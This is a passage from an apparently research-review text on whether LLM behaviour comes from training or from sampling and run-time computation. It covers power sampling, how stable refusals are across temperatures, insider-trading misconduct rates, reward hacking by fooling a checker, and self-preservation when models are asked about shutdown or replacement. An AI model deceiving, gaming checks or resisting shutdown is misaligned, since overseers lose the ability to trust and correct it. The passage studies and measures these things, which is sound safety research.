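| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling gives the two Qwen models about 87 and 86 per cent of the improvement that GRPO gives them. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra computation, gives 67 and 54 per cent. So a good part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from the choice of baseline, which is plain sampling at temperature 1, where these models do badly.

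The programming results are harder to read. GRPO trained the models only on mathematics, so HumanEval and GPQA test how well its effects carry over. Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval for all three models. But with Phi-3.5-mini, the training made programming worse, from 21.3 down to 13.4 per cent, and the 60-point margin says as much about a bad training run as about a good sampler. (The two Qwen base models also have identical scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which is an odd coincidence for models with different training.)

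Later samplers need much less computation. Ji and colleagues avoid the rewriting by trying out several continuations of each candidate token and favouring tokens whose continuations are probable. Their method was up to about ten times faster and raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH500 from 57.7 to 74.8 per cent. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only from places where the model was uncertain. This method scored 75.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was up to 12.6 times faster.

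Simple voting can match reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues drew 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and took the most common one, which scored 78.9 per cent on MATH500, just above GRPO's 78.5. Voting uses more computation than generating a single answer with the GRPO model, but it doesn't need a special sampler or a reward.

Power sampling should help less if reinforcement learning has already sharpened the model. The faster sampler raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 36.2 to 46.4 per cent, but raised the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning only from 49.2 to 50.2 per cent. However, power sampling gave more varied answers than GRPO in a test with eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under power sampling, 62.5 per cent of the answers were duplicates, compared with 83.3 per cent after GRPO.

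### Moving the sampler's effect into the weights

As mentioned earlier, if the reward is the base model's log-probability, the optimum of reinforcement learning is exactly the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. The 1/β appears because the optimum multiplies π₀(y) by exp(r(y)/β), which is π₀(y)^(1/β) when r(y) = log π₀(y). An α of 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. Tomihari and Sato call this kind of reward a self-reward because nobody checks whether the answers are right.

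They then used the link to replace the slow sampler with training, in a method they call power self-distillation. They ran power sampling on 500 training problems and trained the same base model to imitate the stored answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Weights | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.8 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
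| After self-distillation | 64.3 | 72.2 | – |

Under plain sampling, the new weights score 13.5 points higher than the old ones, about two thirds of the gain from power sampling. At a low temperature, they slightly outperform the power sampler that produced their training text. The training used only the model's own text, without reference answers or an outside reward.

Before the training began, a sampler had already produced the distilled model's improvement from the old weights. An engineer who saw only the distilled model would probably still credit its accuracy to training, and the counterfactual test would support that, because restoring the old weights under plain sampling returns the score to 50.8. The question "training or sampling?" therefore needs to specify whether it is about where the effect is now or where the ability came from. The effect is now mostly in the distilled model's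 weights, but the ability came from the base model's probabilities, and the sampler picked out the useful part.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead, which changes the optimum. Every correct text gains by the same factor, exp(1/β), however improbable it was to start with, so the odds between two correct texts don't change. Power sampling favours probable texts whether they are right or wrong, so it improves accuracy only when more probable texts tend to be correct.

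Tomihari and Sato show that, for any one problem, the rate at which accuracy changes as α rises equals the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the current distribution. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy if correct answers have a higher log-probability than wrong ones on average, and lowers it if they have a lower one. When they tested a randomly initialised network, power sampling made the text more probable, but accuracy stayed at zero.

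The planning example gives the opposite result if guessing is right 10 per cent of the time instead of 55. The wrong guess would then be the most probable text, with probability 0.54. Plain sampling would be right 44 per cent of the time, while sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 would be right only 20 per cent of the time.

### Doubts about the samplers

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, accept that these samplers improve scores but doubt that they do so by approximating the power distribution. They argue that none of the samplers gets close to that distribution with any realistic amount of computation.

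Over 400 steps at high α, the rewriting sampler acted like a hill climber, accepting rewrites that raised the probability and then getting stuck. In Ji and colleagues' method, the single most probable trial continuation effectively sets the average over all of them. A third sampler, Power-SMC, grows many drafts in parallel and copies the ones with high weights. When it started with 64 drafts, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the drafts were worth only about eight equally weighted ones, and the final drafts had only six different openings among them.

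If the benefit comes only from finding probable text, a cruder search should also provide it. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 drafts at low temperature, kept the four most probable every 64 tokens, and copied those to get back to 16. This is close to beam search with random extensions. They also trained models directly towards the power distribution with α = 4, using the self-reward, to see how much the target itself helped. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, in per cent.

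| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Trained to match the target | Collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The crude search comes within one point of Power-SMC for every model, but on GPQA it scores 1.5 to 3.2 points lower for all three. An even simpler method, taking the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, does slightly better than Power-SMC on GPQA. The accuracy comparison leaves out Karan and Du's own sampler, so the argument against that sampler is based on how it moves between drafts.

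Training towards the target clearly helped one model. It gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the best MATH500 score of any method and a GPQA score of 41.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points over low temperature on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The Qwen base model collapsed into answers that were far too short, much as the translation systems returned empty translations under exact search. Instruction-tuned models may avoid this because their earlier training makes the length of their answers more stable.

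This also affects how to interpret Tomihari and Sato's self-distillation result, because the student imitated the sampler's actual output. If that output didn't follow the power distribution, the student learned a different distribution. Its accuracy would still stand, but would be weaker evidence for the value of the power distribution itself.

More recent base models seem to gain less from power sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran Karan and Du's method with its original settings on Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the method raised MATH500 accuracy from 76.0 to 78.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning reached 89.3. On AIME, which is harder, it did worse than greedy decoding, scoring 16.7 per cent against 20.0 on the 2024 problems and 20.4 against 23.3 on the 2025 problems. Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices raised its MATH500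 score to 87.7. In this case, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from changing relatively few tokens, but the base model's own probabilities didn't show which ones to change.

A sampling method can improve single answers and still make majority voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found cases where power sampling raised the total probability of correct solutions but lowered the accuracy of majority voting by up to 18.5 points. Voting can work well when many moderately probable solutions agree, and heavy sharpening suppresses those solutions. The paper's fix adjusts the strength of the sharpening for each problem and protects them.

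### What more training can add

The way GRPO computes updates is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay close to what the base model can do. If every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. If each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, over 99 per cent of groups of eight contain no success.

Longer training gives rare successes more chances to occur, and each one makes the next more likely. Tomihari and Sato cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, in which models given prolonged reinforcement learning beat their base models even when both had many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a smaller case in which 2,000 further steps, after training had apparently levelled off, raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.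 The paper treats this as a modest but real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from learning to present answers in the required format.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with the empty groups directly. They identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions added outside information, so the gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of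 attempts.

In all these studies, nobody knows exactly what data the base model was trained on. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The model first learned single rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to one particular letter in at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than 256 tokens.

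The base model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, using shortcuts that combine several rules, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single-rule moves by step 12,500. A model trained only to imitate its own successful answers found fewer shortcuts and made many more invalid moves, because it also copied the mistakes in those answers.

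A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B used logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty where single steps wouldn't fit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits in 16 attempts, while the starting model solved few even in 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that repeated sampling wouldn't find in practice. The result still depends on the run-time procedure, because the 256-token limit ruled out the one-rule-at-a-time solutions. It also depends on earlier training. When Abdulsalam and colleagues broke up the long chains of shortening steps in the pretraining data without changing the number of steps, the model developed far fewer shortcuts.

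*Select and Improve* (2026) found a firmer limit. It taught models to solve problems by reasoning forwards, backwards, or with a mixture of the two, and then applied reinforcement learning. The forwards-only and backwards-only models levelled off at about 60 and 50 per cent on harder problems, and neither invented the other method. The mixed model did better because it could learn which method suited each problem.

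The two results are compatible because "new ability" covers both a shortcut made of familiar rules and a new direction of reasoning, which is a much larger step. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) criticises the evidence in this debate as observational, because nobody had supplied a missing piece of knowledge and tested whether reinforcement learning then picked it up. The artificial tasks partly provide such a test, but their rules are far simpler than those of mathematics or programming.

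### What an equal score says about origin

If a sampler matches reinforcement learning on a benchmark, the base model's probabilities were enough to reach that score without information from rewards. This is nearly true of the 2025 Qwen results on MATH500, and those models could already do the mathematics before GRPO. But it doesn't follow that GRPO worked by sharpening those probabilities, because two procedures can get equally many answers right by favouring different texts.

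In the planning example, the power distribution with α = 4 and reinforcement learning on correctness with β of about 1.09 are both right 86 per cent of the time, so a test on that problem alone would not show how they differ. With the same settings, on the version in which guesses are usually wrong, power sampling drops to 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning reaches 66 per cent if its training included problems of that kind, because it raises the odds of any correct answer by the same factor of 2.5.

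If the training didn't include such problems, the formula doesn't predict the result, which depends on how the network generalises. It can generalise badly, as Phi-3.5-mini did when training on mathematics made it worse at programming. A sampler can't cause this damage because it doesn't change the weights, but it favours probable text everywhere, even where that text is wrong. Ji and colleagues warn that it could sharpen a model's hazardous knowledge or biases as effectively as its mathematical ability.

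All of these experiments measure accuracy rather than goals. Suppose a model can pass a programming test with one honest solution, which has probability 0.3, or with one trick that fools the checker, which has probability 0.1. The remaining 0.6 is spread over 60 different failing attempts. With β = 1/3, reinforcement learning would make the model pass 93 per cent of the time. The checker rewards both ways of passing, so the trick would stay a third as likely as the honest solution and appear in 23 per cent of answers. Power sampling with the matching α of 4 would pass nearly every time and use the trick in about 1 per cent of answers. If the trick were more probable than the honest solution, power sampling would favour the trick instead. The pass rates are similar in either case, so a tester would have to read the passing answers to find out which system uses the trick more often.

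## Experiments that keep the weights and change the token sampler

Researchers can run the same weights at several temperatures, or with several random seeds, without special software. They have done so to test how much refusals, misconduct and stated preferences depend on the sampler. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so two seeds at one temperature give two separate draws.

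### Refusals that change from one draw to the next

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each of the 70,080 answers refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests got more than one verdict across their 20 answers. The table gives the percentage of requests whose verdict changed between the five seeds at a single temperature.

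| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

The overall effect of temperature is nevertheless small. Larsen scores each request by the share of its answers that received the most common verdict, and the average score falls only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at 1.0. Kendall's W is 0.038, where 1 would mean that the four temperatures had the same order of stability for every request. The effect is small because most requests get the same verdict at every temperature. It is still highly statistically significant because the test covers about 3,500 pairs of model and request.

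Full compliance was also rarest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 per cent of answers. Larsen suspects that high temperatures produce less coherent text, which fails to help with the request. Some answers may instead have moved from full to partial compliance, which is not included in this figure. Temperature 1.0 would look safest to an engineer who measured only full compliance, although answers were most stable at 0.

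Changing the sampler can make a model's refusals much less consistent without changing its average refusal rate. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses, and it refuses request A with probability 0.8 and request B with probability 0.2. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses A and always answers B. With plain sampling, it refuses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent of the time. The average refusal rate is 50 per cent under both methods, but the chance that five responses to the same request include both refusals and answers rises from zero to 67 per cent.

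Two quite different models can also have the same average. One might comply with 3 per cent of requests every time and refuse all the others, while a second refuses every request 97 per cent of the time. With five draws per request, the first model's verdicts never change, and the second model's change on 14 per cent of requests. With 20 draws, the second model's figure rises to 46 per cent, so a flip rate means little without the number of draws. The second model is also more vulnerable to a persistent user, who can get an answer to any request by asking often enough. Larsen found that the median expected number of tries was two among the 454 pairs of model and request with at least one full compliance. That figure excludes the other 3,000 or so pairs, where 20 tries produced no full compliance.

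Much of the instability occurs on requests whose harm is debatable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3 per cent were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

Deception seems to be less stable than honesty, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) drew five answers per scenario at temperature 1.0. When the first answer was deceptive, the later ones were often honest, while honest first answers seldom changed. Some of this gap would appear whenever honesty is the more common answer. For example, a model that deceived at random 20 per cent of the time in every scenario would reverse 80 per cent of its deceptive answers when resampled, but only 20 per cent of its honest ones.

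### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, yet 5 to 12 per cent of Larsen's requests changed verdict at temperature 0. One likely cause is that graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding errors. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4 per cent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6 per cent.

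The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also caused some of the changes. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical texts. Among requests with five identical answers, its verdicts differed for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0. If its verdicts varied equally often on the rest of the 876 requests, it could account for about 50 of the 81 changes.

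The flip rate depends on the choice of judge and scoring categories at higher temperatures too. A Llama 70B judge found changes on 32 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's requests across all settings, while a Claude judge found them on 27.3 per cent. For the two models that both judges marked, counting only the answers on which they agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. Treating partial compliance as refusal cut the average across all four models from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent, so more than half of the changes never reached full compliance. Many changes remain under every scoring rule, but the headline figure is closer to an upper estimate.

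Hosted models can also give different answers when the same prompt is repeated. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) called ten model configurations three times on each of 100 moral scenarios, with some configurations at temperature 0 and others at the provider's default. Each configuration changed its yes-or-no verdict between calls on 0 to 7 scenarios. Testers who set the temperature to 0 should still repeat their calls, particularly because faults in the serving software can add variation.

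### Misconduct, values and games

Temperature greatly changes the rate of misconduct in some models. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested seven models in a scenario where a model can commit illegal insider trading. They ran each model 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| Model | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower |
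| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76% throughout, falling slightly |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About zero throughout |

At temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 looks close to Claude 4 Sonnet, but at 0.6 it looks much more like Mistral Small. GPT-5's flat result across temperatures may mean little, since OpenAI's reasoning models generally ignore or reject a temperature setting. The prompt mattered even more than the sampler, as paraphrasing the scenario moved the rate by up to 88.7 percentage points.

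DeepSeek's trading rate rises and then falls as the temperature increases, which also shows that no single token decides the outcome. If one token determined whether the model traded, and greedy decoding usually led to not trading, raising the temperature could only push the rate up towards 50 per cent. The decision must depend on a longer stretch of text, which temperature alters in many places.

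Most other temperature sweeps found little change. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) varied the temperature of OpenAI models from 0 to 1 and found that its two deception scores stayed largely constant. *EMNLP* (2025) tested 14 models as teachers and found that temperature hardly affected their personality scores or moral reasoning. When given prompts designed to draw out harmful content, some of the models gave fewer harmful responses as the temperature rose, which is consistent with Larsen's low compliance at 1.0. *EMNLP* attributes the stable moral scores mainly to training. Its comparison suggests that the weights matter more than the sampler, but the models differ in size and design as well as training.

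Studies of stated values often measure rankings, which temperature is especially unlikely to change. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on six traits. Rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 correlated at 0.976 or higher with those at 1.0, and countries moved by an average of about half a place at most. *GYROval* (2026) likewise found that temperature, within vendors' recommended ranges, changed its value rankings less than any other factor it varied.

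These results partly follow from the formula for temperature. When a single token settles a choice, temperature changes the odds between the options but not their order. Raising the temperature can therefore make individual answers much less predictable, while a study that reports only the ranking would show no change.

Temperature can even make a model appear to play a game better. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models play a game between Row, who gains by matching the opponent's choice, and Column, who gains by not matching. Foster multiplied Row's prize for one of the matches by k. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Row still picks each action half the time, but Column picks the action that gives Row the larger prize with probability 1/k, or 12.5 per cent when k is 8.

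Three open models gave immediate one-letter answers at temperatures between 0.25 and 2. Higher temperatures pushed their choice frequencies towards one half, which is correct for Row but not for Column. The sampler had just added noise, but someone who saw only Row's results might conclude that the model had begun to reason about its opponent.

Averages can mislead here too. With k set to 2 and reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B, playing Row, picked the first action listed in all 1,440 replies. Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts, so the average came to exactly 50 per cent, the equilibrium rate, even though the player was completely predictable.

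### Preferences that a model writes out

In the sweeps so far, the sampler picks an answer, and researchers infer the preference from many answers. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, instead asked models to list likely travel destinations from 300 US airports and give each a probability. Here the sampler picks the names and digits in the list, and even a single greedy answer contains a whole set of preferences.

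The table shows how many different destinations two models named in 20 answers about a traveller from Indianapolis.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 |

Changing the weights shifts the number of destinations by about 70, compared with five at most for changing the sampler, but the two temperatures are close together. The sampler had a larger effect in a wider temperature sweep of the 70B model, averaged over six combinations of airport and traveller. Between temperatures 0.1 and 1.0, the number of destinations rose from 30.5 to 41.8, and the share of probability on the top five fell from 57 to 49 per cent. The average overlap between top-five sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 at temperature 0.2 to 0.81 at 1.0. The changes were uneven from one step to the next, with the clearest differences at the two ends of the range.

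Huang and colleagues conclude that temperature widens the tail of unlikely destinations but doesn't create it, since most of the tail remains under greedy decoding. This conclusion fits their data but depends on the answer format. If the model had named one destination per answer, greedy decoding would normally have hidden every destination except the most likely one.

### Uniform answers and flat results

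A model can also give the same answer every time it is asked. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A program then grouped answers with similar wording.

| Sampler | Questions with all ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
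| T = 1.0 | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| T = 1.0, top-p = 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.55 |
| T = 1.0, top-p = 0.9 | 33.5% | 3.40 |
| T = 0.7 | 30.0% | 2.96 |

Liu concludes that the uniformity comes from the learned distribution, not the sampling procedure. The table only weakly supports this, because all three alternatives narrow the distribution and so could hardly have produced more variety than the baseline. The differences between them are also small enough to be due to chance.

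A smaller test, with 50 questions and five answers to each, did include a flatter sampler. The share of questions with uniform answers fell from 62 per cent at temperature 0.3 to 38 per cent at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore reduced uniformity considerably, though much of it remained. These figures aren't comparable with the table, because five answers are more likely to agree than ten.

The limit on answer length had an even larger effect. When Liu raised it from 40 to 200 tokens, again on 50 questions, the share of questions with uniform answers fell from 32 to 8 per cent. Part of this drop is an artefact, because longer texts score as less similar on Liu's measure even when they mean the same thing.

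The stronger evidence for Liu's conclusion comes from changing the weights. The pretrained version of Qwen3-14B gave uniform answers to only 1.0 per cent of the questions under the baseline sampler. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also supports this conclusion. It drew ten long answers per question at temperature 0.9 and found that the answers expressed more consistent values after alignment training.

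Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model gives one answer with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, and the choice depends on a single token. Ten draws will all agree 90 per cent of the time. This rises to 99 per cent at temperature 0.7 and falls to 63 per cent at 1.5. Training may have created the uneven probabilities, but the sampler also affects how often the second answer appears.

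For a choice like this, a temperature sweep adds no information about the weights beyond an exact measurement at temperature 1, because dividing the log-odds by T gives the rate at every other temperature. Testers learn more from a sweep when the behaviour takes many tokens, as with DeepSeek's insider trading, because no simple formula predicts the result.

If a behaviour barely changes with temperature, the preferred option is far ahead at every token position that determines the behaviour. Suppose the token that begins a refusal has a logit 10 higher than the only alternative. The alternative then appears once in about 22,000 draws at temperature 1 and once in 149 at temperature 2, so a temperature sweep that stopped at 1 would look flat. That result would not show whether reinforcement learning or the original corpus produced the gap, or whether the gap reflects any goal.

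A model's preferred option may also be a mistake. Foster told models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as one in four. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 picked the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, at every temperature that still gave valid replies. This behaviour was stable but failed the task, which required picking the less likely letter some of the time. Once the model could reason and call a random number generator, its average error fell to 0.94 percentage points.

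### Finding a one-in-a-thousand behaviour

Larsen recommends sampling at least three responses per request, which is enough to find the majority verdict about 95 per cent of the time. But the majority verdict is the wrong measure if a single harmful answer matters, because it counts a request that the model answers once in five tries as a refusal.

Greedy tests miss even more, because a behaviour whose first token always comes second will never appear in them, even if that token has a probability of 0.49. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) studied models after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The knowledge seemed to be gone in greedy tests, but ordinary sampling recovered most of it. They found a similar gap when testing aligned models for toxic text.

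*Leak@k* (2025) gives an example of how sampling can reveal a secret answer. The answer begins with the token "1", which the model is unlikely to produce. Once the sampler has drawn that token, the model assigns a much higher probability to the rest of the answer, so nearly all of the protection comes from the first token being unlikely.

If a behaviour appears in one draw in 1,000, the chance of missing it in n independent draws is 0.999^n. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes log 0.05 / log 0.999, or 2,995 draws. When a behaviour never appears in n draws, Scholten and colleagues use a standard binomial bound to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

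| Draws | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Highest rate still plausible if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 45% |
| 300 | 26% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 95% | 0.10% |
| 4,603 | 99% | 0.065% |

Libert and colleagues took 300 draws per temperature, which is plenty to detect a rise from 5 to 53 per cent. But if a model never misbehaved in 300 draws, its true rate of misconduct could still be one run in 200. Comparing samplers at such low rates takes even more draws. A tester would need about 23,500 at each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that a change of temperature had doubled a rate from one to two in 1,000.

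These calculations treat every draw as equally likely to produce the behaviour, but a few prompts may account for most of the risk. An average rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every prompt has that chance, or that one prompt in 1,000 triggers the behaviour every time. In the second case, 3,000 draws from one ordinary prompt would never produce the behaviour, so testers need many different prompts as well as many draws.

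Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk separately for each prompt. If prompt i produces the behaviour with probability p_i, the chance of at least one case in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If each prompt has a one in 1,000 chance (p_i) of producing the behaviour, a test of 100 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of showing it, and a release that handles 10,000 prompts is almost certain to show it.

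Their method uses a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest prompts in a much larger release are to produce the behaviour. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. This pattern predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

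In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This takes much less computation than drawing thousands of answers, but it only approximates the chance that the model gives useful instructions.

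Any such estimate holds only for one sampler. If a single token decides between the behaviour and one alternative, a rate of one in 1,000 at temperature 1 falls to about one in a million at 0.5, so a tester would need three million draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At temperature 2 the rate is 3 per cent and 97 draws are enough. A tester could therefore raise the temperature to find candidate behaviours quickly. But if a behaviour takes many tokens, the higher temperature may make the text incoherent before the behaviour is complete, and the tester can't use a formula to convert the rate there into the rate at a lower temperature. The tester would still have to measure each candidate at the temperature users will get.

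## Experiments that keep the weights and add computation at run time

A temperature setting changes how a model picks each token but adds no computation. Engineers can also add computation without changing the weights, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers, keeping the best of many answers, or feeding the results of its actions back into its context. Any of these can give a system an apparent objective that a quick test of the same weights would not show.

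### Longer reasoning and questions about shutdown

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine reasoning models 953 multiple-choice questions about how they would feel about being switched off. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the answer choices are that the model is okay with this or that it is not. Claude models had reasoning budgets from zero to 16,384 tokens, and OpenAI's models ran at their built-in low, medium and high settings.

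As its reasoning got longer, Claude Sonnet 4 went from accepting shutdown in 60 per cent of its answers to 47 per cent. OpenAI's o3 rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at 71 or 72. Sonnet 4 was the only model whose acceptance fell consistently. With 953 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so it is unlikely to explain Sonnet 4's drop. But Gema and colleagues chose this task from 15 safety tasks because its trends were clear. On most of the others, longer reasoning made little difference or had an uneven effect.

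Gema and colleagues also changed the prompt when they changed the reasoning budget. With reasoning off, they told the model not to think. With it on, they gave the model a number of tokens and insisted, in capital letters, that it use all of them. The shutdown results come from this forceful wording. On other tasks, they also tried a milder wording that let the model stop early, and Claude Opus 4 then lost less accuracy on some of those tasks.

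In one pair of answers, Sonnet 4 was given different token budgets. With 1,024 tokens, it wrote that it might have something like a preference for continued existence, decided that users' interests mattered more, and accepted being unplugged. With 16,384 tokens, it reached the same decision partway through, but then kept writing, described "a subtle reluctance", and changed its answer. When a model has to keep writing after it has reached a decision, doubts about that decision are an obvious thing to write next.

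A newer test shows the opposite trend. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether to replace a deployed AI system with one that scored slightly higher on benchmarks. Each model made the decision twice, once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model favoured its assigned system both times. Random answers would score 25 per cent.

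| Model | Reasoning | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 41.6% |

Migliarini and colleagues report a similar gap between two versions of Qwen3-30B, with 33.2 per cent for the one trained to reason at length and 76.6 per cent for the other. The two versions have different weights, so the gap can't be attributed to run-time reasoning alone.

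Longer reasoning may help a model base its answer on the benchmark figures instead of its role. It may also help the model detect that it is being tested. Adding a statement that the scenario was an evaluation lowered the rate from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent in the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and barely changed it in the non-reasoning version. This is only weak evidence, because the reasoning version's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. A low rate is also not always a sign of good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 23 models, 3.5 per cent, but in a separate test with real benchmark results it often agreed to be replaced by models with weaker results.

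The two studies are compatible because they use different tasks. Migliarini and colleagues give the model figures to compare, and more reasoning can improve the comparison. A question about how it feels to be unplugged contains no figures, so the model has little to reason about except its own account of itself.

### Uncovering a preference or composing one

One reading of the Sonnet 4 result is that the model's short answers follow a learned formula and longer reasoning reveals a preference in the weights. Gema and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that extra computation may surface preferences that short reasoning leaves hidden. The other reading is that the model forms the preference as it writes, just as a person told to write three pages about moving house may end up with a feeling they didn't have on page one.

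The overall rates can't decide between these readings. A model's answer depends on the reasoning it has just written, which is called a trace, so

P(objects) = Σ P(trace) × P(objects | trace)

where the sum covers every possible trace. Suppose the model objects to shutdown 80 per cent of the time if its trace brings up reluctance, and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If reluctance comes up in 20 per cent of traces, the model objects in 40 per cent of its answers. If it comes up in 46 per cent, the model objects in 53 per cent. These are the two rates observed in Sonnet 4, though the other numbers are invented. The weights have to contain both the theme of reluctance and the tendency to act on it. The longer budget only has to give the theme more chances to come up.

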